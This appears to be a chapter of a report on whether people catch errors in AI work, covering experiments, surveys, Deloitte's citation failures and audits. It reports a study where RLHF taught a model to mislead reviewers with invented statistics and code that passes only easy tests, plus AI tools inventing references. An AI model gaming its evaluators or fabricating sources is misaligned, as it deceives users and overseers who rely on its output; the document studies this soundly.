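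Specific warnings do not always lead people to check AI work. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned students about two weaknesses of ChatGPT, its tendency to summarise academic sources inaccurately and its difficulty with complex mathematics. The students then used it for both kinds of work. Those who had received the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students verified the calculations. Some said they had trusted the AI's mathematics from the beginning. Others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate a deadline at work.

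Scientific American gives neither the number of students nor the share of answers that were wrong. The result also shows only whether students checked, not whether they found any errors. Still, the contrast is a bad sign for data analyses, which consist largely of calculations. One possible reason for it is that people who doubt a summary know to open the source, but may not know where to start when they doubt a calculation.

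Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School paid participants for correct answers and told them after each item whether they had been right. According to Scientific American, both measures made people less likely to follow faulty AI advice, but neither stopped them entirely, so lack of effort explains only some of the failures.

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and point out a gap in this research. Nearly all the studies measure whether people end up relying on the AI's answer, but only eight also examine whether people doubted or checked it. The other ten don't show whether a person who made a wrong decision never doubted the answer, doubted it without checking, or checked it and missed the error.

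### Making people stop and think

Software can also force people to think before they accept AI work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. For each task, participants saw an AI-generated plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained one seeded error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. The other two were sound, so the researchers could also measure how often people rejected good work.

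Before giving their final verdict, 45 people had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Another 50 had to consider what would happen if the plan's most important step failed or changed. A further 59 did both, and 60 only clicked a button to continue.

The question about assumptions gave the best results. People who answered it accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than those who answered the "what if" question. But no group differed significantly from the people who only clicked a button, which is the comparison that matters to a company deciding whether to add such a question. Participants rated the combination of both questions most helpful, although it did not measurably reduce overreliance.

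The question about assumptions ranked first in the simple comparison but appears harmful in an additional analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, which makes the result harder to interpret. In the adjusted analysis, the question multiplied the odds of accurate feedback by 0.45. If people without any question were right 60% of the time (odds of 1.5), people given this question would be right only about 40% of the time (odds of 0.675).

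The adjusted analysis reverses another result. People judged faulty drafts less accurately than sound ones in the simple comparison, but apparently more accurately after adjustment. Both reversals would make sense if the adjusted model had mistakenly predicted wrong verdicts instead of right ones. In that case, the question about assumptions would have helped considerably. Until somebody resolves the contradiction, the experiment is poor evidence for or against such questions.

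Forced reflection has worked in simpler settings. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced their overreliance but frustrated them. Participants judged single suggestions about nutrition, which are much easier to think through than a six-step plan with a draft of several hundred words.

### Answers that win approval

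AI errors may be hard to notice partly because of how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The developers then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong but convincing one, this process can reward persuasion as much as accuracy.

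Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect with two models that were small by 2024 standards. The first answered questions about long texts and argued for its answers. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the text. This reading task had two versions, one with a reward model based on general preferences between chatbot answers and one with a reward model made for the task. The second model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one.

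| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers that people accepted, before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted, after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Reviewers approved more answers after the model's training, but the answers were correct hardly more often. The reviewers had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes for the reading task both before and after the training and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs.

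After training, the model backed its wrong answers in the reading task with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. In the programming task, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because the students usually wrote only two or three simple tests. The model learned to write programs that passed easy tests but failed hard ones. Its code also became harder to read, so the students had to rely even more on their tests.

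Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code. During training, the software had cut the texts so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer, so it could only guess and then argue well for its guess. The reward model was not given the texts at all.

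When Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-reward version with complete texts and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. They repeated only this version and did not test the new answers on people. They also found that about a third of the programming problem descriptions had been too long for the model to read in full, but they did not rerun the programming training. They still consider the danger plausible and say that training on users' own feedback has already led some commercial systems to mislead people.

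These objections do not affect the measurements of the reviewers' performance. Capable adults who had the source text accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers, whatever made those answers so persuasive. Wen and colleagues also found that training a model on whether its answers were actually correct made it mislead people far less often. Developers can do the same when a program can check the answer, such as a sum, but not easily when the task is to choose a sensible definition or forecasting method.

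### Missing skill, missing effort or missing data

These causes call for different remedies, and some experiments make it possible to separate them. Skill can be measured by how often people are right without the AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked more than 420 people and the model GPT-5-mini questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the majority answer of the people was right on 49.9%. The majority was right on fewer than a third of the questions the model got wrong (8.9% of all questions, out of 31.1%), and greater vigilance would not have been enough for the rest.

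Help from the AI did not close this gap. On questions where the model was unsure, Xu and colleagues showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because people agreed more often with the model's correct answers. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but only 5.3 points, and not statistically significant, where it was wrong.

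Lack of effort is more likely to be the problem when people can do the task but do it worse with AI, as the consultants did. The same applies to the students who ignored the warning about mathematics, if they were able to do the calculations. But effort depends partly on whether people suspect an error, since few would redo work that seems finished and correct.

Missing data is the easiest of the three to fix. The marketing professionals could not judge a forecasting error without knowing typical sales, and adding that one number would have given them a chance. Access to sources has helped in other experiments. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people who saw only the relevant passages of a document judged AI answers faster than people who had the whole document, and about as accurately. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations and sources with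 308 people. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone made them more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers. Users may nevertheless ask for explanations rather than sources. Five of the 20 chart makers in Lee and colleagues' study said they would trust ChatGPT more if it justified its decisions.

People can also check work well when they can test it. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), 917 students worked on programming exercises with an AI system whose code contained bugs, some of them its own and some inserted by the researchers. The inserted bugs were mostly small changes to the code's logic. Nearly 90% of the 2,636 sessions were successful. A programming exercise has a definite goal, and students can run the code to see what it does. Dissanayake and colleagues studied programmers who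 had similar advantages but still missed most of the seeded errors at first. The programmers fixed about half after learning how their earlier programs had failed.

Eight of nine marketing professionals noticed a flaw that, like a failed test, could be seen without knowing statistics. The request mentioned a range from $800 to $1,200, but a clearly separated step showed that the AI had tried $1,000. No comparable clue showed that the AI had left out holidays, so the professionals would have had to think of holidays themselves.

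## Usage logs, surveys and interviews: how often people check

Virk and Liu told their participants to expect mistakes, but a manager rushing to finish a report gets no such warning. Usage logs, interviews and surveys cover ordinary work, where a wrong figure can lose a company money or a client. But researchers didn't plant the errors in this work, so they don't know how many there were. If half of all AI analyses go unchecked, the damage may be small because people skip those that are probably right or hardly matter, or large because they skip those with serious errors.

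### What people type after Claude has built something

Anthropic, which develops Claude, examined 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week for its *AI Fluency Index* (2026). Its model Claude Sonnet 4 recorded whether each of 11 behaviours occurred in each conversation. In 1,209 conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. The table shows how much more or less often users showed some of these behaviours in those conversations than in the others.

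| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several messages | +9.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned the reasoning | −3.1 |

Users gave more instructions but examined the result less. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because groups of this size would differ by more than about 3 points by chance at most one time in 20.

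Anthropic suggests three other explanations. Polished work may look finished, so users see no need to question it. The tasks may differ, since facts matter less in designing a screen than in legal analysis. Or users may check the work elsewhere, by running the code, testing the app or showing the draft to a colleague. A shop owner who compared Claude's total with the till records but typed nothing more would count as not having checked. One who asked Claude to explain its reasoning would count as more critical, although the explanation might be as wrong as the total.

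The sample contains only conversations with several exchanges, so it leaves out some of the least careful users, such as those who asked one question and pasted the answer into a report. Anthropic also thinks these users were mostly early adopters. The sample covers a week in January, but the year is unclear because the main text gives 2026 and a footnote gives 2025.

Anthropic advises people to stay in the conversation because users who refined the work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to identify missing context. Anthropic describes these figures as correlations, and they don't show that talking to Claude for longer makes people more critical. A user who points out that something is missing is already refining the work, and a longer conversation gives more opportunities to object.

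Clicks on sources are a more direct record of checking, although someone who opens a source may not compare it with the answer. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study of several AI chat systems that cite references. ChatGPT's users interacted with references the most, but they hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Participants were mostly satisfied and often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even on systems whose references were less accurate.

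### Which checks would have exposed Shop C

*Vibe Analysis* interviewed 18 data visualisation practitioners in September and October 2025. Most said they did not fully trust AI models. Four shared AI results openly, ten shared them after modifying or verifying them, and four used them only internally.

However, their checks were mostly quick. The table shows each check applied to the invented example of the three shops, where a duplicated product entry raised Shop C's revenue from 60 to 90 thousand and the total from 240 to 270 thousand.

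| Check | Practitioners who mentioned it | Would it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for visible errors | 8 | Only if the reader knows roughly what Shop C earns |
| Spot checks | 5 | Only if the reader happens to recalculate Shop C's total |
| Summary statistics | 5 | Yes for the row count or total, probably not for the minimum, maximum or average |
| Running the code | 4 | No, because it gives 270 again |
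| Comparing with the raw data | 3 | Yes, if the reader adds up Shop C's sales |
| Asking the same or another AI model | 3 | Perhaps, if the model looks for duplicates |
| Reading the code | 2 | Only if the reader suspects duplicates |
| Comparing with a trusted outside source | 2 | Yes, if the source gives the true total |

Spot checks can fail even when people do them carefully. If the owner picks rows from the combined table and looks them up in the sales file, every row matches a real sale, including the duplicates. Recalculating shop C's total would reveal the error, but an owner who picked a shop at random would have a one in three chance of choosing it.

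One practitioner described checking "the min, the max, the middle" against the source data. Suppose the sales file contains 2,400 sales averaging 100 each, including 300 sales of the duplicated product that also average 100. The combined table then has 2,700 rows instead of 2,400 and a total of 270,000 instead of 240,000, but the smallest, largest and average sales are unchanged.

At most five of the 18 mentioned either of the two checks most likely to expose this error, a comparison with the raw data or with a trusted outside source. Other checks would work better for other errors. One practitioner had received a temperature map from an AI model with hot places in blue and cold ones in red, which a glance is enough to catch. But another described AI code that runs but groups the data incorrectly, and its results look fine at first glance, much like those for Shop C.

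Few practitioners read the code, partly because some work in tools such as Excel and cannot program. The interviews lasted 28 minutes on average, so people may have left out some of their checks. The researchers also warn against treating the counts as estimates for the whole profession.

### The two thirds who do not check

The best-known survey result on this subject is that 66% of employees rely on AI output without checking it. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, are among those who repeat it. The original source, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), supports a weaker claim, that 66% had done so at least once. The researchers asked employees how often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information" at work. Of those employees, 34% chose "never", 24% chose "rarely", and 42%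 chose an answer from "sometimes" to "very often". The 66% figure includes everyone who did not choose "never".

The researchers also asked how often employees checked the accuracy of AI output before using it, and 56% answered "most of the time" or "always". Since 66% and 56% add up to 122%, at least 22% usually check but have skipped checking at least once, if the same people answered both questions.

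The whole study surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The university's article *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* puts the number of workers at 32,352. Those who used AI at work answered anonymously, but the researchers suspect they still under-reported careless use. Fifty-six percent said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. This doesn't show that skipped checks caused the mistakes, since people can also make mistakes after checking.

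In other surveys, the share of people who check ranges from about a third to more than four fifths, partly because the questions differ. The table compares Ryser and colleagues' survey and the Melbourne study with two others, *Alignment Debt* (2025) and *Verification Without Distrust* (2026).

| Survey | Reported habit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Debt* | Cross-check AI output against outside sources | 84.6% |
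| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Verify accuracy most of the time or always | 56% |
| *Verification Without Distrust* | Always verify numbers | 51.6% |
| Ryser and colleagues | Always verify the information | 38% |

A question's wording can also lead people to overstate how often they check. *Verification Without Distrust* asked people what kinds of output they "always verify", which assumes that they always verify something. People may also count a glance as a check. Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants said they verified everything but also accepted AI summaries uncritically. The researchers recommend comparing such answers with chat logs.

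The usual ways of checking also work better for some questions than others. In *Alignment Debt*, 64.5% of those who checked used Google as their main tool. A shop owner can use a web search to confirm a country's population, but not to find out what Shop C earned last year. People with poor internet connections checked slightly less often than others, probably because checking requires a connection.

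A quarter of Ryser and colleagues' participants said they decided whether to check based on the possible consequences. One participant was more likely to verify an answer if a mistake would do more harm, if they knew less about the subject or if the answer seemed less logical. The first condition agrees with Lijo's model, but the last would not have prompted a check of Shop C, because its figure did not look illogical. Ryser and colleagues recruited their 192 participants, mostly from Germany and Switzerland, through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages may not apply to managers elsewhere.

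The headline of CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey*, that a third of workers rarely check AI output before using it, is hard to interpret. It is based on a December 2025 survey by the company Resume Now of 1,012 employed US adults, 59% of whom had not used AI tools for work. The result depends on whether these people answered the question about checking and, if so, what they had in mind.

### Errors that people suspect and errors that they found

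Some companies have asked professionals whether AI errors got past their checks. Macabacus' *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026) is a press release about a survey of the company's own users. In the survey, 62% of respondents believed that an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past 12 months, so the headline, which mentions only clients, is wrong. The release gives the number of users (75,000) but not the number who answered. Macabacus sells software for checking financial models and documents, so it benefits if firms worry about such errors.

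Many of the respondents were guessing. The release reports that 46% thought an error had "probably" got through without anyone catching it. If this is a share of all respondents, as the wording suggests, only about 16% knew of an actual error. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, instead treats it as 46% of the 62%, which would mean that about 29% of respondents were guessing and 33% knew of an error. Published failures at consultancies prove that such errors reach clients, but errors that went unnoticed can't be confirmed.

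The guess may still be reasonable. Suppose a firm sends out 200 AI-assisted documents a year, and each has a 1% chance of containing an error that the firm's checks missed. The chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%, by the same calculation as for formulas in a workbook.

A professional at this firm would be right to answer "probably", even though 99% of the documents have no such errors. We can therefore infer little from the 62% about how often a given document is wrong. These errors also don't necessarily come from skipping checks. Randall reports that 85% of respondents spend at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated work before it goes to a client.

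Among analysts and associates, 43% said AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of vice presidents and directors, who often review that work. The senior staff may have been less reassured because they had found mistakes, or because they had less experience with the tools.

In Workiva's survey *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences*, 26% of executives said that internal audits had detected AI errors that had reached external audiences or board members. This is better evidence than a guess, but it depends on how thoroughly companies check. A company without such audits would detect no errors this way, even if it had made some. Workiva also has an interest in the result because it sells reporting software.

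The survey's respondents were 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals and 367 institutional investors, according to Compare the Cloud's *A Quarter of Finance Executives Have Watched AI Errors Reach Their Boards*. That article also says 84% of executives are confident in AI output without human review, whereas Workiva's wording is "at least somewhat confident". FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* puts the equivalent figure for practitioners at 76% and reports that 47% of the investors actively look for AI errors in company disclosures. These investors are end readers, but most end readers lack their training and have less money at stake.

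### What people count as verification

Databox's *Using AI You Don't Trust* (2026), a June 2026 survey of just over 100 business users, combines questions about checking with a small test. Databox sells software that connects AI tools to company data, and it presents the lack of such a connection as the main cause of the problem.

Of the respondents, 74% had at some point used or shared work based on an AI figure that later turned out to be wrong. Among the 44 who used AI daily for analysis, the share was 91%. Databox calls daily users the most exposed, but they run more analyses, so more of them would have used a wrong figure at some point even if each analysis were as reliable as an occasional user's.

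In the previous 30 days, 86% of respondents had done something they considered verification. The most common method was asking a different AI system (37%), followed by doing a rough mental check (32%), comparing the result with a number they already trusted (30%) and asking a colleague (29%). Only 23% had recalculated the figures from the source data.

Databox regards only the last of these as real verification. That is too strict, because comparing a total with a trusted number is reconciliation, the quickest way to find the error at Shop C. Even counting both methods, many people would still be unprotected. At most 53% had used either one in the previous month, assuming nobody used both, and some of the trusted numbers may have been wrong or unrelated to the total.

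For the test, respondents saw an AI-generated business summary with three errors, together with the data needed to check it. They chose from a list that contained the three errors and three false objections. Five per cent found all three errors, 51% found one and 25% found none, which leaves 19% who found two. The average detection rate was therefore about 35%:

(0.05 × 3 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.51 × 1) / 3 ≈ 0.35.

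The rate would probably be lower without a list, because the list told people what might be wrong. It also made guessing easy, and 28% selected at least one false objection. For example, 14% objected to a correct average.

Databox also reports that respondents who recalculated figures from source data at work found nearly three times as many errors in the test as those who asked another AI system. The survey had few respondents, so each group was small, and people who recalculate figures may be better with data anyway. But the two methods also give the checker different information. One marketer in the survey asked an AI tool to analyse several hundred call transcripts. The tool based its confident conclusions on only four of them and didn't mention this. A second AI system that saw only those conclusions could not have noticed the problem.

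## Faulty AI-assisted reports that reached clients and the public

Professionals who say an AI error has probably reached a client are often guessing, but some such errors are on public record. In 2025, outsiders found invented references in two reports that Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, wrote for governments. Letters and emails released since then show who checked one of them, the Australian report, and what they missed.

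### The Australian welfare review

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte in December 2024, for about A$440,000, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which governs penalties for people on income support. Deloitte had to verify whether the code of the underlying computer system matched the law and the department's policies.

On 1 July 2025, three days before the final version was due, a DEWR employee emailed Deloitte a list of twelve "formatting issues", which DEWR (2025) later released under freedom of information law. Nine were broken footnote links and three concerned page numbers. Someone had evidently gone through the footnotes, but testing the links could not expose the invented books, because the references to them had no links. Deloitte delivered the report, dated 4 July, and the department published it.

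Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, then read in the report that Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, had written a book outside her field. Rudge had never heard of the book and concluded that it was either an AI's invention or "the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

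On 22 August, seven weeks after the date of the report, a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* asked the department about four works cited in it. According to the query, which is in letters released by DEWR (2025), Crawford had confirmed that two books under her name did not exist. The report cited one of them on five pages. An article by Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist. The fourth work was a real article by Terry Carney under a false title. The report cited it to support modular system design, but the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

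The next query concerned *Amato*, a leading case on "robo-debt", an earlier automated scheme for claiming debts from welfare recipients. The report quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that contains no such paragraphs. It also misspelled the judge's name and, in three places, gave the case number of an unrelated migration case.

In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released, Deloitte wrote that at the end of the project its staff had used ChatGPT and Deloitte's own AI tool, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and to "complete and format citations". Completing a citation is riskier than formatting it, because a language model asked for a missing title or page number can produce one that is plausible but false. Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some but not all of the errors.

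This explanation fits some of the false references better than others. DEWR's files include the replacements that Deloitte proposed. For Carney's article, Deloitte proposed the real title, in the same issue of the same journal, so the tool may well have garbled a genuine reference. For Adams's article, supposedly a 2012 article about social security, Deloitte proposed one from 2014 about the office of Australia's information commissioner. If that had been the original source, the tool would have changed the title, journal, year and subject, so it seems more likely that the original sentence had no source.

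Deloitte also admitted that, with the department's consent, it had used a ChatGPT-based tool to help analyse the system's code. The first published version of its report did not disclose this. In RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), Rudge argues that nobody can trust the recommendations because "the core analysis was done by an AI", but Deloitte admitted only that the tool supported the analysis. None of the errors in the released correspondence concerned the code analysis, but an outsider would have needed the department's code to find such an error.

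Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed DEWR of the cause of the errors. DEWR's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, replied that nobody had told DEWR that AI was the cause, and demanded the final instalment back. Deloitte repaid A$97,587, or 22% of the fee.

In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". This seems to conflict with its earlier statement that staff had reviewed the AI output in accordance with their training and firm policy. The department could not have told from the finished report whether someone had skipped the review or done it badly.

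Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a full review of the report, and a corrected version appeared on 3 October, but DEWR replaced that version in February 2026 to make further corrections, according to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). A table in DEWR's files, which goes through the original references one by one, suggests why errors survived. Three footnotes gave an ombudsman's report the number 3 instead of 2. The table marks two of them as wrong and the third as accurate, even though whoever compiled it knew that the report contained errors. The comments mostly concern whether a work exists and whether its names, dates and links are right, rather than whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

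The Department of Finance also asked Deloitte how it knew that similar errors did not "remain undetected elsewhere" in its work, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). By December 2025, the partner responsible was leaving. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) describes a review of Deloitte's status as an approved government supplier.

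### The health workforce plan

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador hired Deloitte in March 2023 to plan for its shortage of health workers. The contract was worth C$1.1 million (Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, *Health Human Resources Plan to Improve System Underway as Contract Awarded*, 2023). The province eventually paid almost C$1.6 million in eight instalments for a 526-page report (Paoli, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, 2025).

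The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador published the plan on 29 May 2025. The plan forecast staffing for 21 occupations over ten years and made more than 100 recommendations. In the announcement, *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (2025), the health minister predicted that the plan would help strengthen health care, and the government said work on many recommendations had already begun.

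*Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, an article on the local news site The Independent, exposed at least four false references almost six months after the report's release. One was cited for the claim that payments to attract and keep staff cost less than replacing them. Martha MacLeod, listed as a co-author of that study, said her team had never done such an analysis and had never had the financial data for it. Another was cited for the claim that local recruitment is usually the cheapest strategy. Gail Tomblin Murphy, listed as an author, said the paper did not exist and that she had worked with only three of the six other people named.

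The other two references were about virtual care and the strain on respiratory therapists during the pandemic. The link in the reference about therapists led to the right journal but to an article on a different subject. A check for broken links, like the one at DEWR, would not have caught the error.

At this point, the use of AI was only a suspicion. A few days later, Deloitte Canada admitted that it had "selectively used" AI to support a small number of citations, but denied using AI to write the report. The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report* also quotes Deloitte's assurance that the corrections would not affect the findings. Tomblin Murphy suspected much heavier use of AI, but nobody has established this.

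In The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*, a government spokesperson said that Deloitte stood by its conclusions and had promised to review all the citations. The firm therefore vouched for its conclusions before it knew how many citations were false.

The government also had a reason to play down the problem, since it had paid for and published the plan, although under a previous administration. Internal emails obtained for *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026) list Deloitte among those who approved a draft of the government's press statement. The health department says it consulted Deloitte only to confirm the timeline of the review. The minister was not comfortable with the draft and wrote her own statement.

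Deloitte did not say whether it would refund any of the fee, and Brake's account from August 2026 mentions no repayment. A resident, Chris Bruce, complained to the province's professional body for accountants, which opened an investigation but ended it in May 2026 without considering the merits. The province had signed the contract with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that is not registered with the body, and the registered accounting firm, Deloitte LLP, had no part in the report. According to Bruce, readers would see only the name "Deloitte" until the last page. Buyers who cannot judge the work may rely on that name, even though the professional body's rules apply to a different Deloitte company.

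### When a finding depends on its references

In both countries, Deloitte argued that the false references did not affect its conclusions. The corrected version of Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025), which accompanied the Australian report, says the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content". Whether this is true depends on what the references supported. A reader can check what else supports a claim that cited a false reference, and whether the recommendation still follows without that claim.

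| Finding or claim | What would support it | Effect of a false reference |
|---|---|---|
| The computer system follows the law | Analysis of the code and the legislation | None on the code analysis, but possibly serious for the reading of the law |
| The province will need a certain number of nurses | Staffing data and a forecasting model | None, unless the model uses figures from the false source |
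| The pandemic put respiratory therapists under stress | Other research | Little, because the claim is uncontroversial |
| Payments to keep staff save money | A study of costs and departures | The claim has no support until someone finds another study |

The reference mattered most clearly for the claim about payments. Suppose the province pays 100 nurses 5,000 dollars each to stay, and replacing a nurse costs 40,000 dollars (all these figures are invented). The payments cost 500,000 dollars, so they save money only if they prevent at least 13 departures. A minister cannot tell from common sense whether they will, and MacLeod's team never did the kind of study that would help answer that. Deloitte's claim may still be true, and the province might want the payments even at a net cost, but the false reference gave no reason to expect savings.

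The health department's defence is stronger. It told Brake that the plan's long-term value lay in its forecasting model, which the false references did not affect. That is correct if the model does not use the references, but it is no evidence that the forecasts are right. The model could contain a formula that leaves out an occupation, and checking the references would not reveal it.

Replacing a false reference with a real one does not show that the original claim was based on evidence. According to Futurism, Rudge said that Deloitte had replaced single invented references with five or more new ones. The claims may have had plenty of support all along, or the writers may have made them first and looked for support once someone objected. Bruce similarly argues in The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report* that research should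 begin with the literature and then draw conclusions. If five studies support a claim and five contradict it, someone who searches only for support will still find five real references.

False references are also a sign of how carefully a team worked. Suppose half of all teams check their work carefully and let an invented reference through in 2% of reports, while the others do so in 20%. A reader who finds one should then raise the chance that the team was careless from 50% to 91%:

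0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02) ≈ 0.91.

These rates are invented, and a team that is careless with footnotes may still write its code carefully. But a client who finds an invented reference has good reason to ask for proof that somebody checked the calculations.

### Why references are what people find

The clients did not discover these errors. The Department of Finance learned of the Australian ones from the media, according to an Australian Greens press release, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*. Rudge needed only to know Crawford's work to spot an error, and Tomblin Murphy could say at once that she had not written a paper attributed to her. Anyone can search for the work named in a false reference, and often the person named as its author can deny having written it.

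A wrong calculation is harder for outsiders to detect than a false citation. If a consultant's report gave Shop C's revenue as 90 thousand instead of 60 thousand, an outsider could not find the error by checking a library catalogue, and no author would write in to object. The outsider would need the sales file, which the client is unlikely to publish.

Published cases therefore greatly overrepresent errors in references. Suppose that among 1,000 reports, 100 contain an invented reference and another 100 contain a wrong calculation. Outsiders look up the references in 10% of reports and notice 80% of the invented ones in those reports. They have the data to repeat the calculations in only 1% of reports, where they find half of the errors. On average, the public hears of eight reports with invented references (100 × 0.10 × 0.80) but only 0.5 with wrong calculations (100 × 0.01 × 0.50). Invented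 references therefore appear 16 times as common as wrong calculations, although both occur equally often.

The number of known cases can also rise while the work improves. If the number of reports with invented references falls from 100 to 50, but outsiders now look up the references in half of all reports, they will expose 20 cases (50 × 0.50 × 0.80) instead of eight.

News of earlier cases may have led journalists to check Newfoundland's health plan for false references. In September 2025, CBC/Radio-Canada reported apparently AI-generated references in the province's Education Accord, a plan for its schools that had cost more than C$755,000. The Australian case made international news in October. In November, The Independent reported false references in the health plan, which had been online since May.

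In 2026, critics questioned publications that KPMG, PwC and Accenture had issued themselves rather than for a client. Unlike the Deloitte reports, these were not advice that a government had paid for. GPTZero raised several of the cases, and it has a commercial interest in finding them because it sells tools for detecting AI-generated text. That interest matters most when the evidence is its own software's classification of a text as AI-generated, and less when the evidence is a missing source, because anyone can look for the source.

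### Court filings

Courts are much better placed to catch invented references. If a lawyer cites a nonexistent decision, the opposing side would benefit from discrediting the document and can look for the decision in databases of court decisions. The judge can also demand a copy of the decision and penalise the lawyer.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case, a passenger's lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the court. The judge ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce copies, and in June 2023 fined them and their firm US$5,000.

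Readers of a consultant's report rarely have this combination of motive, access and power. Rudge knew enough to recognise a false reference but had no authority to demand the evidence behind it. Deloitte's original *Statement of Assurance* told outside readers not to rely on it and disclaimed any duty of care to anyone but the Australian government. DEWR had the power to demand corrections and money, but used it only after a journalist called.

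Courts also leave a written record, which makes cases easier to count. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, which had passed 500 entries by November 2025. A consultant's report with a false reference usually enters no database, and the client may prefer to settle the matter privately, so the count doesn't show that lawyers are more careless than consultants. The total can also rise without filings getting worse, because judges and opposing lawyers who have read about earlier cases are more likely to check citations.

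Even in court, errors in references are easier to catch than errors in calculations. To contest a calculation of lost earnings, the other side usually needs the underlying records and an expert who can redo the work. If the expert's fee is more than the sum in dispute, a wrong figure may go unchallenged.

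## Financial audits: what happens when checking is delegated

Hardly anyone who buys a company's shares can inspect its ledger. The usual solution, which long predates AI, is for an outside accountant, the auditor, to examine the company's records and sign an opinion on whether its accounts are fair. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion. Regulators then re-examine some of the audits to see whether the auditor did the work, which makes auditing one of the few kinds of delegated checking with published failure rates.

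### How an audit works

A company's managers prepare its accounts. The auditor considers where the accounts are most likely to be wrong, for instance because managers have recorded sales too early, and then collects evidence. The auditor compares invoices with deliveries and payments, asks banks directly for account balances, watches employees count the stock, and tests the company's safeguards, such as a rule that two people must approve a payment.

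Auditors traditionally check a sample of the records. A random sample of 60 invoices has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong invoice if one in 20 is wrong, but only a 45% chance if one in 100 is. Auditors therefore also select the largest and most unusual items to check.

The errors an auditor can find also depend on which records the auditor starts from. An auditor who takes recorded sales and looks for the deliveries behind them can find invented sales but not missing ones. To find missing sales, the auditor has to start from the deliveries and look for each one in the ledger. Similarly, the landlord whose AI-made table left out three tenancies would have had to start from the leases and look for each one in the table.

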